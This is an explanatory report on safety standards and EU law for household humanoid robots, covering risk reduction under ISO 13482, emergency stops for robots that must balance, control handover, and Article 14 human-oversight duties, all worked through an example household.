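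The heart tablet is a harder case because the standard does not apply to robots that are medical devices. ISO/TR 23482-2, a set of guidelines for applying the standard (ISO, 2019), gives the example of a mobile robot that serves food and drinks and also dispenses a patient's medication. Such a robot belongs to both categories, so its maker should consider the standards for both. If a maker sells a robot only for housework and another company later changes the software to add a medicine function, the second company has to assess the risks again under the guidelines.

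### How a manufacturer reduces risk

The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A mug of hot tea is a hazard wherever it stands, but the risk depends on how likely it is to scald someone and how severe the scald would be.

The manufacturer first identifies the hazards of its particular robot. An annex lists typical hazards, but the manufacturer must also look for others that arise from the robot's design, intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must pay particular attention to the uncertainty of the robot's decisions and the hazards from wrong ones. It must pay the same attention to differences in users' knowledge and physical condition, people or pets jumping in front of the robot, and uncertainty about the objects it handles. All of these apply in a home with a frail woman, a visiting child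 and a table full of mugs.

Next, the manufacturer estimates the risk from each hazard and decides whether it is acceptable. The standard has no single threshold for acceptable risk, because it depends on the application and the intended use. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer reduces it in a fixed order: first through the design, then through protective measures, and last through information for the user.

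ISO explains this order by noting that features built into the robot are likely to keep working, whereas even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow instructions. For example, an arm too weak to break a finger stays weak if the software crashes, but a sensor that stops a stronger arm can break. A warning in the manual doesn't protect people who won't read it, such as a six-year-old.

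The manufacturer then evaluates the remaining risk, shows that it is acceptable and describes it in the handbook. The manufacturer can check its work by methods such as inspection, practical tests, measurement and examining the software.

### A full mug that looks empty

Clause 5.12 of the 2014 edition covers hazards from incorrect autonomous decisions and actions. Suppose the robot is clearing the table and mistakes a full mug for an empty one. It turns the mug over to put it in the dishwasher and spills hot tea down the grandchild's arm. Nothing in the robot has broken, and the harm comes entirely from a wrong judgement.

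Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so the manufacturer can reduce risk by lowering either. It can make the robot's decisions more reliable, so that the robot seldom mistakes a full mug for an empty one, or it can limit the effect of a wrong decision.

As an invented example, suppose the robot handles one full mug a day and misjudges 2% of them by sight, which causes about seven spills a year. If it also weighs each mug as it lifts it, and this catches 95% of the mistakes, the rate falls to about one spill every 2.7 years. This assumes that weighing works as well on the mugs the robot misjudges by sight as it does on others. Both checks might fail on a thin china cup in a dark colour, because the robot can't see the tea and the full cup weighs no more than an empty stoneware mug.

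The robot could instead limit the effect of a mistake by keeping every mug upright and emptying it slowly over the sink. It would still misjudge seven mugs a year, but the resident would normally lose only a cup of tea each time. This is the better first choice here because it also covers mistakes that nobody foresaw. A careful manufacturer would still add other measures.

| Step | Measure for the mug | How it could fail |
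|---|---|---|
| Design | Keep every mug upright and empty it over the sink | Someone bumps into the robot on the way |
| Protective measures | Weigh each mug, and pause when a child comes within reach | A sensor misses the tea or the child |
| Information for the user | Tell adults to keep children away while the robot clears hot drinks | Nobody reads the manual |

Some decisions have effects that can't be limited. The robot has to choose the right tablet the first time, and asking a person to check the label makes its choice more reliable. This method therefore allows for deferral, but it uses the person only as an extra sensor.

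### Operating modes and who controls them

The 2014 edition defines three operating modes. In manual mode, a human operates the robot directly, either nearby or from a distance, for example with buttons or a joystick. In autonomous mode, the robot carries out its assigned task without direct human intervention. Semi-autonomous mode lies between them. In the 2019 guidelines, ISO illustrates autonomous mode with a robot that tidies up or prepares drinks. Its example of semi-autonomous mode is a carrier robot that keeps its balance and avoids obstacles while a person steers it.

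These modes describe how much a person intervenes, but give little indication of who approved the task. The standard's example of autonomous mode is a mobile servant robot waiting for a command. A robot that fills the bath by itself and then waits for permission to touch the resident could be in autonomous mode throughout. The manufacturer has to add the confirmation point as a separate feature.

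Switching modes changes how much control a person has. The standard distinguishes the operator, whose job is to change the robot's settings and to start, monitor and stop it, from the beneficiary, who receives the service. It calls both users, and one person can fill both roles. In the example household, the daughter may well be the operator and her mother the beneficiary.

The definition does not specify who designates the operator. A family will probably choose whoever is best at using a phone, and that person could then decide when the robot acts on its own in someone else's home.

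A sensible arrangement would let anyone in the house, including the child, stop the robot, since a needless stop usually does little harm. The robot should need the resident's agreement to run baths in autonomous mode or to switch to manual mode for a remote operator, who would be able to see into her bathroom.

### From "personal care" to "service" robots

In 2021, ISO marked the 2014 edition for revision. It put a draft of the second edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, to a vote between August and November 2024. In June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition remained current.

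The new title reflects a wider scope. The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots in both personal and commercial use, so a humanoid that serves coffee in a hotel would fall under the same standard as one that serves it in a home. The draft still excludes medical devices, as well as cleaning robots and lawnmowers that have their own standards. It also has no requirements on transporting people, so a company whose humanoid carried the resident from her bed to a chair would need other guidance for that task. The draft mainly covers the safety of people, whereas the 2014 edition extends to pets and property where appropriate.

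The standard now has a separate clause on cyber security and data privacy, which was overdue because service robots can have cameras in bedrooms. The user-interface clause covers multiple command devices and protection against unauthorised use. Password protection could stop the six-year-old from giving the robot orders, but it couldn't settle a disagreement between the resident and her daughter if both have the password.

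The draft also has a detailed method for deciding how dependable a safety function must be. The manufacturer considers how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether the person could avoid it. The last factor matters a great deal around frail people, because someone with a walking frame can't jump back from a falling mug as most adults can.

In 2019, ISO expected robots to become more autonomous and thought future revisions would probably expand the clause on autonomous decisions. In the 2024 draft, that clause still takes up about one page of more than 120, roughly the same as in 2014, while the annex on the performance of safety functions takes up 17. Page counts are a crude measure, but these fit the state of the field, because engineers have very little experience specifying good decisions compared with their long experience of specifying reliable speed limiters.

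### Harm and entitlement

Suppose the robot keeps the mug upright, empties it into the sink and scalds nobody. Its manufacturer has dealt with the risk of scalding. But the resident hadn't finished her tea, which she likes cold, and she will start hiding her cup if this happens every afternoon.

The hazard and risk method would not flag this, because she came to no harm. In a similar case with more at stake, BSI's leaflet advises that a person carrier robot should ensure the passenger is correctly seated before it moves off. A seat sensor can detect whether the resident is sitting properly, but not whether she agreed to go.

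The 2019 guidelines make the manufacturer responsible for judging carefully which decisions a robot can make by itself without an unacceptable risk of harm. Since robots' autonomous decisions were still simple, ISO assumed that the manufacturer is fully responsible for the robot's autonomous actions. The robot can't be responsible, and a user who has used it as intended isn't either.

This arrangement works well for an injury such as a scalded arm, because the company chose the sensors and wrote the software, while the resident only left a mug on the table. It works less well for deciding whom to let in at the front door, because the manufacturer has no more authority than the robot to make that decision.

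Today's humanoids tidy whole rooms using software trained on examples, and even their makers can't predict every movement. If anything, that strengthens the case for holding the manufacturer responsible, because the resident can predict even less. But it also makes the manufacturer's judgement harder, and existing guidance only partly helps. ISO's (2021) report on machine learning in machinery covers systems designed to act within specific limits, but not those designed to act beyond specified limits with unpredictable effects. A humanoid that learns new chores from its owner could come close to that boundary.

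### Jae-Seong Lee's criticism

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that the revision does not go far enough for robots in homes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he says that safety depends on how robot and human keep changing each other's behaviour, so it isn't a fixed property of the machine. For example, a resident who notices that the robot always slows down for her may stop looking out for it, which puts her at risk if it fails to detect her. A test of the robot alone would not show that she had become less careful.

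Lee accepts that the standard and its guidelines acknowledge hazards such as unpredictability and incorrect autonomous decisions, but he objects that they lack binding criteria, test methods and enforcement for the hazards that arise between person and robot. He thinks the revision either leaves the hardest problems for later editions or handles them in advisory language, which in an ISO standard means "should" (a recommendation) rather than "shall" (a requirement).

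The point about enforcement seems misdirected, since enforcement is a job for governments and courts. In the European Union, once the Official Journal cites a standard, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. An annex in the 2024 draft relates ISO 13482 to the EU's Machinery Regulation.

Lee is on firmer ground about tests. ISO has published test methods to accompany the 2014 edition, but the manufacturer determines which tests its robot needs and can justify using others. A compulsory test would be feasible for some narrow decisions. A laboratory could present the robot with 300 full mugs of many shapes and colours. If the robot really misjudged 1% of such mugs, its chance of getting all 300 right would be

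$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

A perfect score would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%. But with one full mug a day, an error rate just under 1% still allows three or four mistakes a year. Testing how a resident's habits change over months of living with a robot would be far harder, and Lee worries most about this kind of hazard.

When ISO published the 2014 edition, no exhaustive and internationally recognised data existed on how hard a robot can hit someone before it causes pain or injury, so ISO could not responsibly set complete numerical limits. It hoped that a future edition would include fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

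But measurements don't settle whom the limits should protect. Lee makes this point persuasively, asking whose way of walking sets the baseline and whose idea of acceptable risk goes into the requirements. A committee has to choose a reference person, even if only implicitly. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, yet Lee says the working groups that shape the standard do not systematically include them. If the reference person is a healthy 40-year-old, a robot could meet every limit and still knock over the resident in the example.

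Still, there is a good case for keeping the standard general. Hazards vary with the robot, its task, and how closely it works with people. The 2014 edition came out long before companies offered humanoids for private homes, but it still requires their makers to consider wrong decisions, unexpected movements and users of differing abilities. A list of approved actions written in 2014 would have been out of date within a few years. Manufacturers may also use measures that the standard doesn't describe, as long as these reduce risk at least as much. Even Lee opposes confining robots to well-defined conditions, which would be an obvious way to make the rules more specific. He argues that a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in standardised rooms isn't really a domestic humanoid.

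The drawback of a general standard is that the company assesses its own product for an intended use that it wrote. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, which restrains it somewhat, but it decides what was foreseeable. The best solution is probably to keep the general standard and add compulsory tests for a few decisions that nearly every home robot makes, such as whether a container holds hot liquid or whether someone is in the way. Older people should help choose those tests, because they know how they move about their kitchens.

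### Transferring control under ISO/IEC TS 8200

Switching a robot from autonomous to manual mode takes time and can go wrong partway through. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, addresses this problem for automated AI systems in general. It deals with controllability, the ability of a human or another outside agent to intervene in how a system works. It covers observing the system's state and changing it, the process and cost of transferring control, reacting to uncertainty during a transfer, and verifying that all this works.

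Suppose the robot is supporting the resident as she steps into the bath. It loses track of her left foot and requests a remote operator. The operator needs to know the robot's state, including how much of her weight rests on its arm, which a camera may not show. The handover also needs a definite moment when responsibility passes to the operator. The robot should keep holding her until the operator confirms that they have control, or there could be a second or two when neither is in charge.

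The main drawback of a handover in this case is the delay. If the operator needs 20 seconds to connect and another 10 to understand the scene, the handover takes half a minute, which is longer than the resident can stand on one leg. A handover makes sense only if the robot can keep her safe until the operator takes over, so the robot should request an operator before she lifts her foot, or else help her back to a seat by itself.

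The connection could also drop after the operator has taken over. The robot then has to detect the loss, take back control and lower her gently onto the seat. The manufacturer can test this by cutting the connection at many points while the robot supports a weighted dummy.

Even a flawless transfer needs the resident's permission, because she is undressed and the operator is a stranger with a camera. She may prefer to sit on the edge of the bath and wait for her daughter.

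## Emergency stops for robots that must balance

Anyone in the house can trigger an emergency stop by pressing a red button or shouting "stop", while a handover needs a trained operator and a working connection. For a washing machine or a factory arm bolted to the floor, the emergency stop is usually the most dependable form of human control. It is less dependable for a legged humanoid, which needs power to stay upright. Cutting the power can make the robot fall on the person who wanted it to stop.

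The most detailed treatment of this problem comes from a study group at IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also publishes standards. According to Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, the average humanoid is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. As a rough model, suppose it falls like a rigid pole of height $h$. The top of the pole hits the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gh} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.63} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s}$$

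or about 25 km/h. If the pole starts at rest, leaning by five degrees, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A robot with limp joints would crumple and land less hard, but one with locked joints would fall much like the pole. A healthy adult might get clear in that time, but a woman with a walking frame probably wouldn't.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that manufacturers know of no case in which a humanoid has seriously hurt or killed someone. That is only mildly reassuring, because humanoids are just starting to enter workplaces and some now weigh nearly 90 kg.

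### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses power to bring the machine to rest in a controlled way, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest in the same way but leaves the power on.

Suppose the robot in the example household is carrying a pan of boiling water from the hob to the sink when the six-year-old runs into the kitchen. His mother presses the stop button.

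| Stop category | What the robot does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0: power cut at once | Its legs give way or lock, and it falls with the pan | The water and the robot could both land on the child |
| 1: controlled stop, then power cut | It steadies itself, puts the pan on the worktop, kneels and switches off its motors | It keeps moving for several seconds after the order |
| 2: controlled stop, power kept | It plants both feet and stands still, holding the pan level | It still depends on the motors and software that may have caused the emergency |

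Category 0 suits many machines because so little has to work for it to succeed. It is the worst choice for the robot with the pan, but it makes more sense if the robot is already sitting down, or if its arm is crushing someone and its software no longer responds.

Standing still is probably the best first response here, because the child can run past without meeting a moving robot. But ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, accepts only categories 0 and 1, which both end with power to the motors removed. A humanoid that freezes on its feet hasn't completed an emergency stop, because it still has to reach a pose it can hold without power, such as kneeling or lying down.

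A humanoid on a wide, heavy wheeled base avoids much of this difficulty because it stays upright when someone switches it off. It might still drop the pan, and it can't climb stairs, but it may be the better design for a single-storey home.

### What the robot decides after the order

Once the mother has pressed the button, the robot has to choose where to put the pan, which way to turn and where to kneel, because she can't approve each movement in the second or two available. The emergency stop therefore combines her command to stop with the robot's own decisions about how to do it. Even where the law requires a stop function, someone has to design how the robot makes those decisions.

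A button press also gives the robot very little information. The mother may have pressed it because her son was about to run into the pan, or because his finger was caught behind the robot's knee. Kneeling is sensible in the first case but would crush his finger in the second. A well-designed robot might freeze first, check its joints for unexpected resistance, and accept a few spoken commands, such as "put it down" or "let go". It would also need a fallback in case nobody speaks, because it can't hold boiling water indefinitely.

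Prather and Keller explain why existing standards handle emergency stops badly for robots that must balance. Most contain the requirement that "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A humanoid stopped mid-step may have to put its foot down, swing an arm or lean back to avoid falling, and any of these movements could hit someone. Taken literally, the requirement could rule out the movement that prevents a fall.

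One proposal classifies robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At level 0, the robot cuts power. At level 1, it applies brakes, although a humanoid with every joint braked can still topple. At level 2, it curls up to make itself smaller and cover parts that could pinch someone, regardless of its surroundings. Neura Robotics, a German company, takes a similar approach with its 80 kg humanoid. According to Mint, the robot tries to regain its balance after a fault and collapses onto itself if it can't.

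At level 3, the robot looks at its surroundings and plans the safest way to come to rest. A sublevel adds enough reserve power in the joints to do this even after the main supply fails. At level 4, the robot always moves so that a sudden failure would not endanger anyone nearby, for example by keeping its weight where it would fall away from people.

A higher level isn't always safer. A level 3 robot depends on seeing the child, whereas a level 2 robot curls up the same way every time, which is easier to test and predict. Level 4 would be best if a robot could achieve it, but a robot between the child and his grandmother may have no safe direction to fall.

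Keeping people at a distance is no easier. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height, adjusted for its speed and direction. When someone enters the zone, the robot keeps both feet on the ground and practically stops moving. For a robot 163 cm tall, the zone covers about 8.3 square metres, so the robot would stand still whenever anyone came close enough to talk to it.

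### Predicting whether a stop will work

Since a stop is a manoeuvre that can fail, researchers have begun to estimate its chance of success before anyone presses the button. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) starts with a fixed stopping routine, which has to keep the robot balanced and bring it to a safe final pose. A neural network then learns from which states the routine succeeds. In simplified form, it estimates

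$$V(s) = P(\text{safe pose before a fall} \mid \text{stop begins in state } s)$$

where the state $s$ includes the robot's posture and speed. When the robot stands with both feet on the floor, $V$ might be close to 1. It would be lower halfway through a long stride. The researchers ran the monitor on a real Unitree G1, a small humanoid, but they consider it unsafe and impractical to learn the boundary from falls on real hardware.

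Such a monitor could also change how the robot moves before an emergency. If the designers required $V$ to stay above 0.99 whenever the robot carried hot liquid, it would take shorter, slower steps to keep the human's stop button useful.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) goes further by training the stopping routine itself. The system also estimates whether the robot can still stop on its feet and, if it can't, switches to a separate routine for falling. In simulation, the G1 came to a stable stand in 96.4% of 179,650 trials. The trials began from recorded human movements unlike those in its training.

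That is an impressive result given such varied starting points, but about one stop in 28 still failed. At that rate, a household robot stopped once a week would fail to stop safely about twice a year. The rate in a real kitchen could be lower, because the robot would mostly walk slowly, or higher, because the trials did not include a child pulling at its arm.

Success rates of this kind fit poorly with how engineers usually certify safety functions. For important functions on industrial robots, they typically have to show fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Prather and Keller argue that this measure isn't enough for balance, because a humanoid can fall while every component works as designed. If the child runs into its legs, for example, the relevant measure is how often the robot recovers from such a collision. They point to autonomous vehicles, where engineers already analyse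 dangerous behaviour that occurs without any fault.

### The IEEE Humanoid Study Group's findings

The study group began by trying to classify humanoids but decided not to define them, because a strict definition would exclude robots that people regard as humanoid and a loose one would include almost anything with a face. It recommends classifying all robots by physical abilities, behaviour and use. It also warns that a single scale would make a classification less useful, much as one autonomy level can't describe a whole robot.

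Its example scales show why the household is a demanding setting. A legged humanoid is at level 3 of 4 on the movement scale because it balances and takes steps. A home with a frail woman and a child is at the top level of the scale for the people around the robot, level 4, which is for vulnerable populations. The same robot in a fenced-off part of a warehouse would score 0 on that second scale.

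The group regards stability as the main barrier to using humanoids near people. It found no published standard test methods specifically for humanoids, so it proposed six kinds of stability test.

| Test | What the robot does | What testers could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose while testers push or pull it | The strongest push it withstands |
| Walking | Crosses flat, sloping and uneven ground | Stumbles and falls |
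| Carrying loads | Moves objects of different weights and sizes | Falls while carrying a load |
| Manipulation | Picks up, places and assembles objects | Accuracy and margin of stability |
| Fall recovery | Reaches a safe pose after testers unbalance it | Success rate and force of impact |
| Human interaction | Hands a person an object or guides them | Contact forces and the person's comfort |

The examples are for simple lifting and carrying in industry, and none involves pressing the stop button partway through a task. A test for home robots could combine several of them. Testers could give the robot a pan of water, place a child-sized dummy nearby, and press the button at 200 different points in the robot's stride. They would record how much water reached the dummy and where the robot came to rest. The group recommends combined tests for uses that need them, but admits that good results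 on set tests haven't been shown to guarantee good performance in real work.

For its chapter on human-robot interaction, the group collected 50 survey responses from specialists and laypeople and drew on 12 interviews with potential users. Respondents wanted several kinds of stop, from immediate power removal to a controlled return to a safe state. They also wanted some stops to be automatic and others that people could trigger.

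A stop button on the robot's body works only if someone can reach it. The resident may be in a chair across the room, and her daughter shouldn't have to lean past a pan of boiling water to press it. The group therefore suggests that accessible remote stops may be necessary. A wireless button on the resident's walking frame would be one solution, provided the robot also responded safely to a lost signal or a flat battery.

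People near the robot also need to predict what it will do. The group recommends smooth movements with obvious goals, and suggests that a robot could turn its head or shine a light in the direction it is about to move. It could also use speech, sounds or a screen. Using several signals helps people who can't see or hear one of them, but too many can confuse or annoy. Lights need agreed meanings, because a flashing amber light could mean that one robot is stopping but that another is about to turn.

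Signals also matter during a stop, because the robot may move in ways nobody asked for. If it said "Putting the pan down on my left", the mother could pull her son to the other side. Respondents also thought people overestimate humanoids because the robots look human. A child may assume a robot facing him has seen him, even if its cameras have missed him. The survey is useful for finding out what people expect, but it would take experiments to show which signals work in a noisy kitchen.

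The group's report is a roadmap for standards and has no binding requirements. It proposes that IEEE and the standards body ASTM first develop measures of stability and repeatable tests, which ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, would then turn into minimum safety thresholds. Aaron Prather, who led the group of over 60 people, calls the report "a starting line, not a finish line" in *IEEE study group publishes framework for humanoid standards* (Oitzman, 2025). He expected the standards to take another 18 to 36 months, which would mean between March 2027 and September 2028.

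### ISO 25785-1

ISO is developing the first international safety standard written for robots that must balance. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have legs, wheels or another way of moving, and any number of arms.

The title doesn't include the word "humanoid". ZDNet Korea reports an explanation from Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade group Association for Advancing Automation. She said the industry finds it hard to agree on a definition because robots differ so much in their arms, legs and wheels. The committee instead grouped together robots that can fall over when they lose power. This is sensible, because a four-legged robot without a head can also fall on someone, while a humanoid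 on a stable base may not need the same rules.

The project fills a gap between existing standards. According to MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't address the risks of moving around. ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings.

In February 2026, Franklin said the target for publication was about May 2028, 36 months after the project's approval, which she called fast for a standard. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. In June 2026, ISO listed the document as a committee draft under consultation. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says the next stage is broader comment and voting across ISO, followed by final approval. The requirements could therefore still change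 considerably.

### The gap between factory and home

ISO 25785-1 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A factory manager can train the staff, mark out an area where the robot might fall and keep children away. These measures do not work in the resident's kitchen. The draft explicitly excludes household robots and mentions ISO 13482 as a source of requirements for them.

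The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 gives limited guidance on falling. It requires manufacturers to minimise instability, but Prather and Keller note that the tests it refers to come from wheelchair standards. Those tests don't cover a machine that stays upright by constantly correcting its balance and moving its feet. A manufacturer must therefore decide for itself what counts as an adequate emergency stop.

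The study group also seems to underrate the danger of falls at home. It warns that a falling humanoid could trap a toddler, a pet or an elderly person, yet its table of risks for general home assistants lists privacy, overreliance and the difficulty of working in clutter. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* similarly contrasts stability and lifting in warehouses with trust, physical contact and ethics in elder care. Those concerns are real, but a falling robot is more dangerous to a frail person than to a warehouse worker.

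Other standards may narrow the gap. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on a new international standard for testing walking robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. Such tests could help buyers compare robots, but they don't determine how safe a robot must be near a child. In *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, ISO recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

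Until a household standard covers balance, a manufacturer could apply the factory requirements and add tests that account for frail adults and children. It could also limit what the robot does near people. A legged humanoid that can't yet stop safely while holding boiling water should leave the pan on the hob and ask an adult to drain it.

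## Human oversight in European Union law

A company that sells humanoids to households in the European Union must obey the law even where no suitable standard exists. Suppose it launches a robot there in March 2027. The robot walks, connects to the home's Wi-Fi and uses neural networks to recognise objects and people. The company advertises it for tidying, fetching things and helping frail people around the house.

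The most relevant EU laws are the AI Act, which regulates artificial intelligence according to how risky its use is and covers human oversight in Article 14, and the Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines. In July 2026 the EU amended both through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and changed how the two laws apply together (final text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

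| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for AI systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, and new AI requirements for machinery |

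The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Omnibus did not delay the first of these duties. It did not move the January date either, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). But in March 2027 Article 14 will not yet apply to the new robot, however risky it is.

A company that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's new duties, including human oversight, until it significantly changes the design. This rule is hard to apply to humanoids because their makers improve them through software updates. An update that taught the robot to lift a person would surely count as significant, but one that made it better at folding towels probably wouldn't.

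### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, lists five things the system must enable its overseers to do. The list below uses the daughter from the example household as the overseer.

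| The overseer must be able to | The daughter and the robot |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems | She knows that it confuses similar white boxes and notices when it does |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She still reads the label after the robot has brought the right box 200 times |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether "tablet found" means that it read the label or only recognised the box |
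| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She tells it to leave the medicine to her |
| Intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state | She presses the button, and it kneels before switching off |

The requirement for a safe state suits a robot that must balance. The right to reverse an output does not help once someone has swallowed a tablet, so a person must have the chance to override the robot before it gives medicine.

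In most cases, a human on the loop is enough to satisfy Article 14. The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A care home whose robot opened the door to familiar faces might therefore need two staff to check each visitor, though courts could decide that a doorstep isn't "remote".

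The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the robot, such as a pause before it touches anyone. The provider can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation or person using the system under its own authority. For instance, a care home could arrange for someone on each shift to answer the robot's calls.

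For a robot that wipes tables in an office, a stop button and clear instructions might be enough. The same robot needs stronger measures when it carries hot soup past a woman with a walking frame, and stronger still if it plans whole afternoons without instructions. But the article has no scale for matching measures to risks, so two careful companies could choose different ones. It also doesn't specify a fallback if the overseer fails to respond.

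### When a home robot is high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. One is to have a use that the AI Act lists as sensitive, such as selecting job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The list includes emotion recognition but not housework. If the company advertised that its robot could tell from the resident's face or voice that she was sad, the company would normally have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027.

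An AI system is also high-risk if it is either a product that certain EU laws require an independent body to assess before sale, or a safety component of such a product.

The Omnibus narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only to assist users, improve performance or provide convenience. That exempts much of what a home humanoid does, such as choosing a shelf for the cups or planning the order of the chores. But under a second paragraph, any AI system still counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

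These two paragraphs support opposite conclusions when the robot mistakes a full mug for an empty one and scalds the grandchild. The software that judges mugs is there for convenience, but its mistake injures a child. The company would have a weak case for saying that the software worked as designed and so didn't malfunction, because the software is meant to guess correctly. The Omnibus also explains that the definition should cover AI that could harm people's health and safety, which this software plainly could.

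Even if the mug software is a safety component, it must still meet the requirement for an independent assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires one for six categories of product, according to a European Parliament summary. Four are conventional items such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", whether sold separately or built into a machine. An ordinary chore planner doesn't perform a safety function in this sense, but a neural network that detects people and stops the robot's arm does.

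The AI Act's requirements would originally have applied directly to high-risk machinery. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few articles apply, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. That spares them duplicate paperwork, but until the Commission adopts those requirements, nobody knows exactly what oversight of a high-risk household machine will involve.

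| What the robot does | Likely position | Duties on human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies and plans chores | Usually not high-risk | None under Article 14 |
| Uses a self-evolving network to detect people and stop its arm | High-risk machinery | New machinery requirements by August 2028 |
| Infers the resident's mood from her face | Normally high-risk because of its use | Article 14 from December 2027 |
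| Manages her medication as a medical device | High-risk if medical device law requires independent assessment | Article 14 from August 2028 |

The last row is a little surprising. A company that sells its robot to manage medicine could bring it under Article 14, because medical devices stayed in the part of the Act that applies in full. A company that sells the same body for housework might never have to comply with that article.

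### Is a humanoid a household appliance?

All this assumes that a home humanoid is machinery in the legal sense. The definition covers an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application, and a humanoid easily fits it. But *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. Our robot has Wi-Fi, so it is radio equipment, and its maker sells it for housework in private homes.

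If an authority accepted that the robot was an appliance, the Machinery Regulation would not apply. The robot would probably fall outside the high-risk category too, because radio law lets a manufacturer assess the health and safety of its own product, and under the Omnibus an independent assessment that concerns only radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk. A 66 kg walking robot could therefore face lighter rules than a factory robot because it works in a kitchen.

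The better reading is that the robot is machinery. Dishwashers and vacuum cleaners do one job and don't physically assist people, whereas a humanoid's hazards come mainly from its moving body. The regulation aims to protect consumers as well as professional users, and the draft of the new ISO 13482 links the standard for service robots to it. But the exclusion does not mention humanoids, so a company could argue for the other reading. The Commission could settle the question with a sentence of guidance.

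### What the Machinery Regulation requires

If the regulation does apply, the company must meet its essential health and safety requirements from the first sale. These cover foreseeable conditions of use as well as the intended use. If non-professionals are likely to use the machine, even if the company didn't intend them to, the company must also supply essential safety information on paper, so that residents have it even if they can't find the manual online.

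**Self-evolving behaviour.** The risk assessment must include hazards that may develop after the sale as the machine's behaviour evolves in the way its maker intended. The certification company Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation gives no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour". On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only systems that keep learning in use, such as a robot that learns how a particular resident walks. That reading would exclude a robot whose network stays fixed between updates.

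Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* sets out a broad reading, under which a network with fixed parameters may also count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new situations. Nearly every learned safety function in a humanoid would then need independent assessment. Intertek sells such assessments, so it has an interest in the broad reading. That reading still has some merit, because a fixed network can surprise the resident as badly as one that is still learning. The narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "evolving", but it would let a company avoid independent assessment by freezing its software before sale.

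Control systems must prevent faults and foreseeable human errors from causing hazardous situations. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine's own learning nor an operator may alter those limits in a way that creates danger. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and space, keep data about its safety-related decisions for a year, and be correctable at all times.

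For the robot in the kitchen, this would rule out learning to move faster near the resident because she had never complained. But a task is harder to define for a general-purpose humanoid than for a packing machine. If the company defines the task as "helping around the house", the limit restricts the robot very little.

A requirement on ergonomics is also well suited to humanoids. Where relevant, self-evolving machines must respond to people appropriately, through words, gestures or movements, and communicate what they are going to do and why. If a robot says "I'm taking your cup because it looks empty", the resident can object before the robot takes it.

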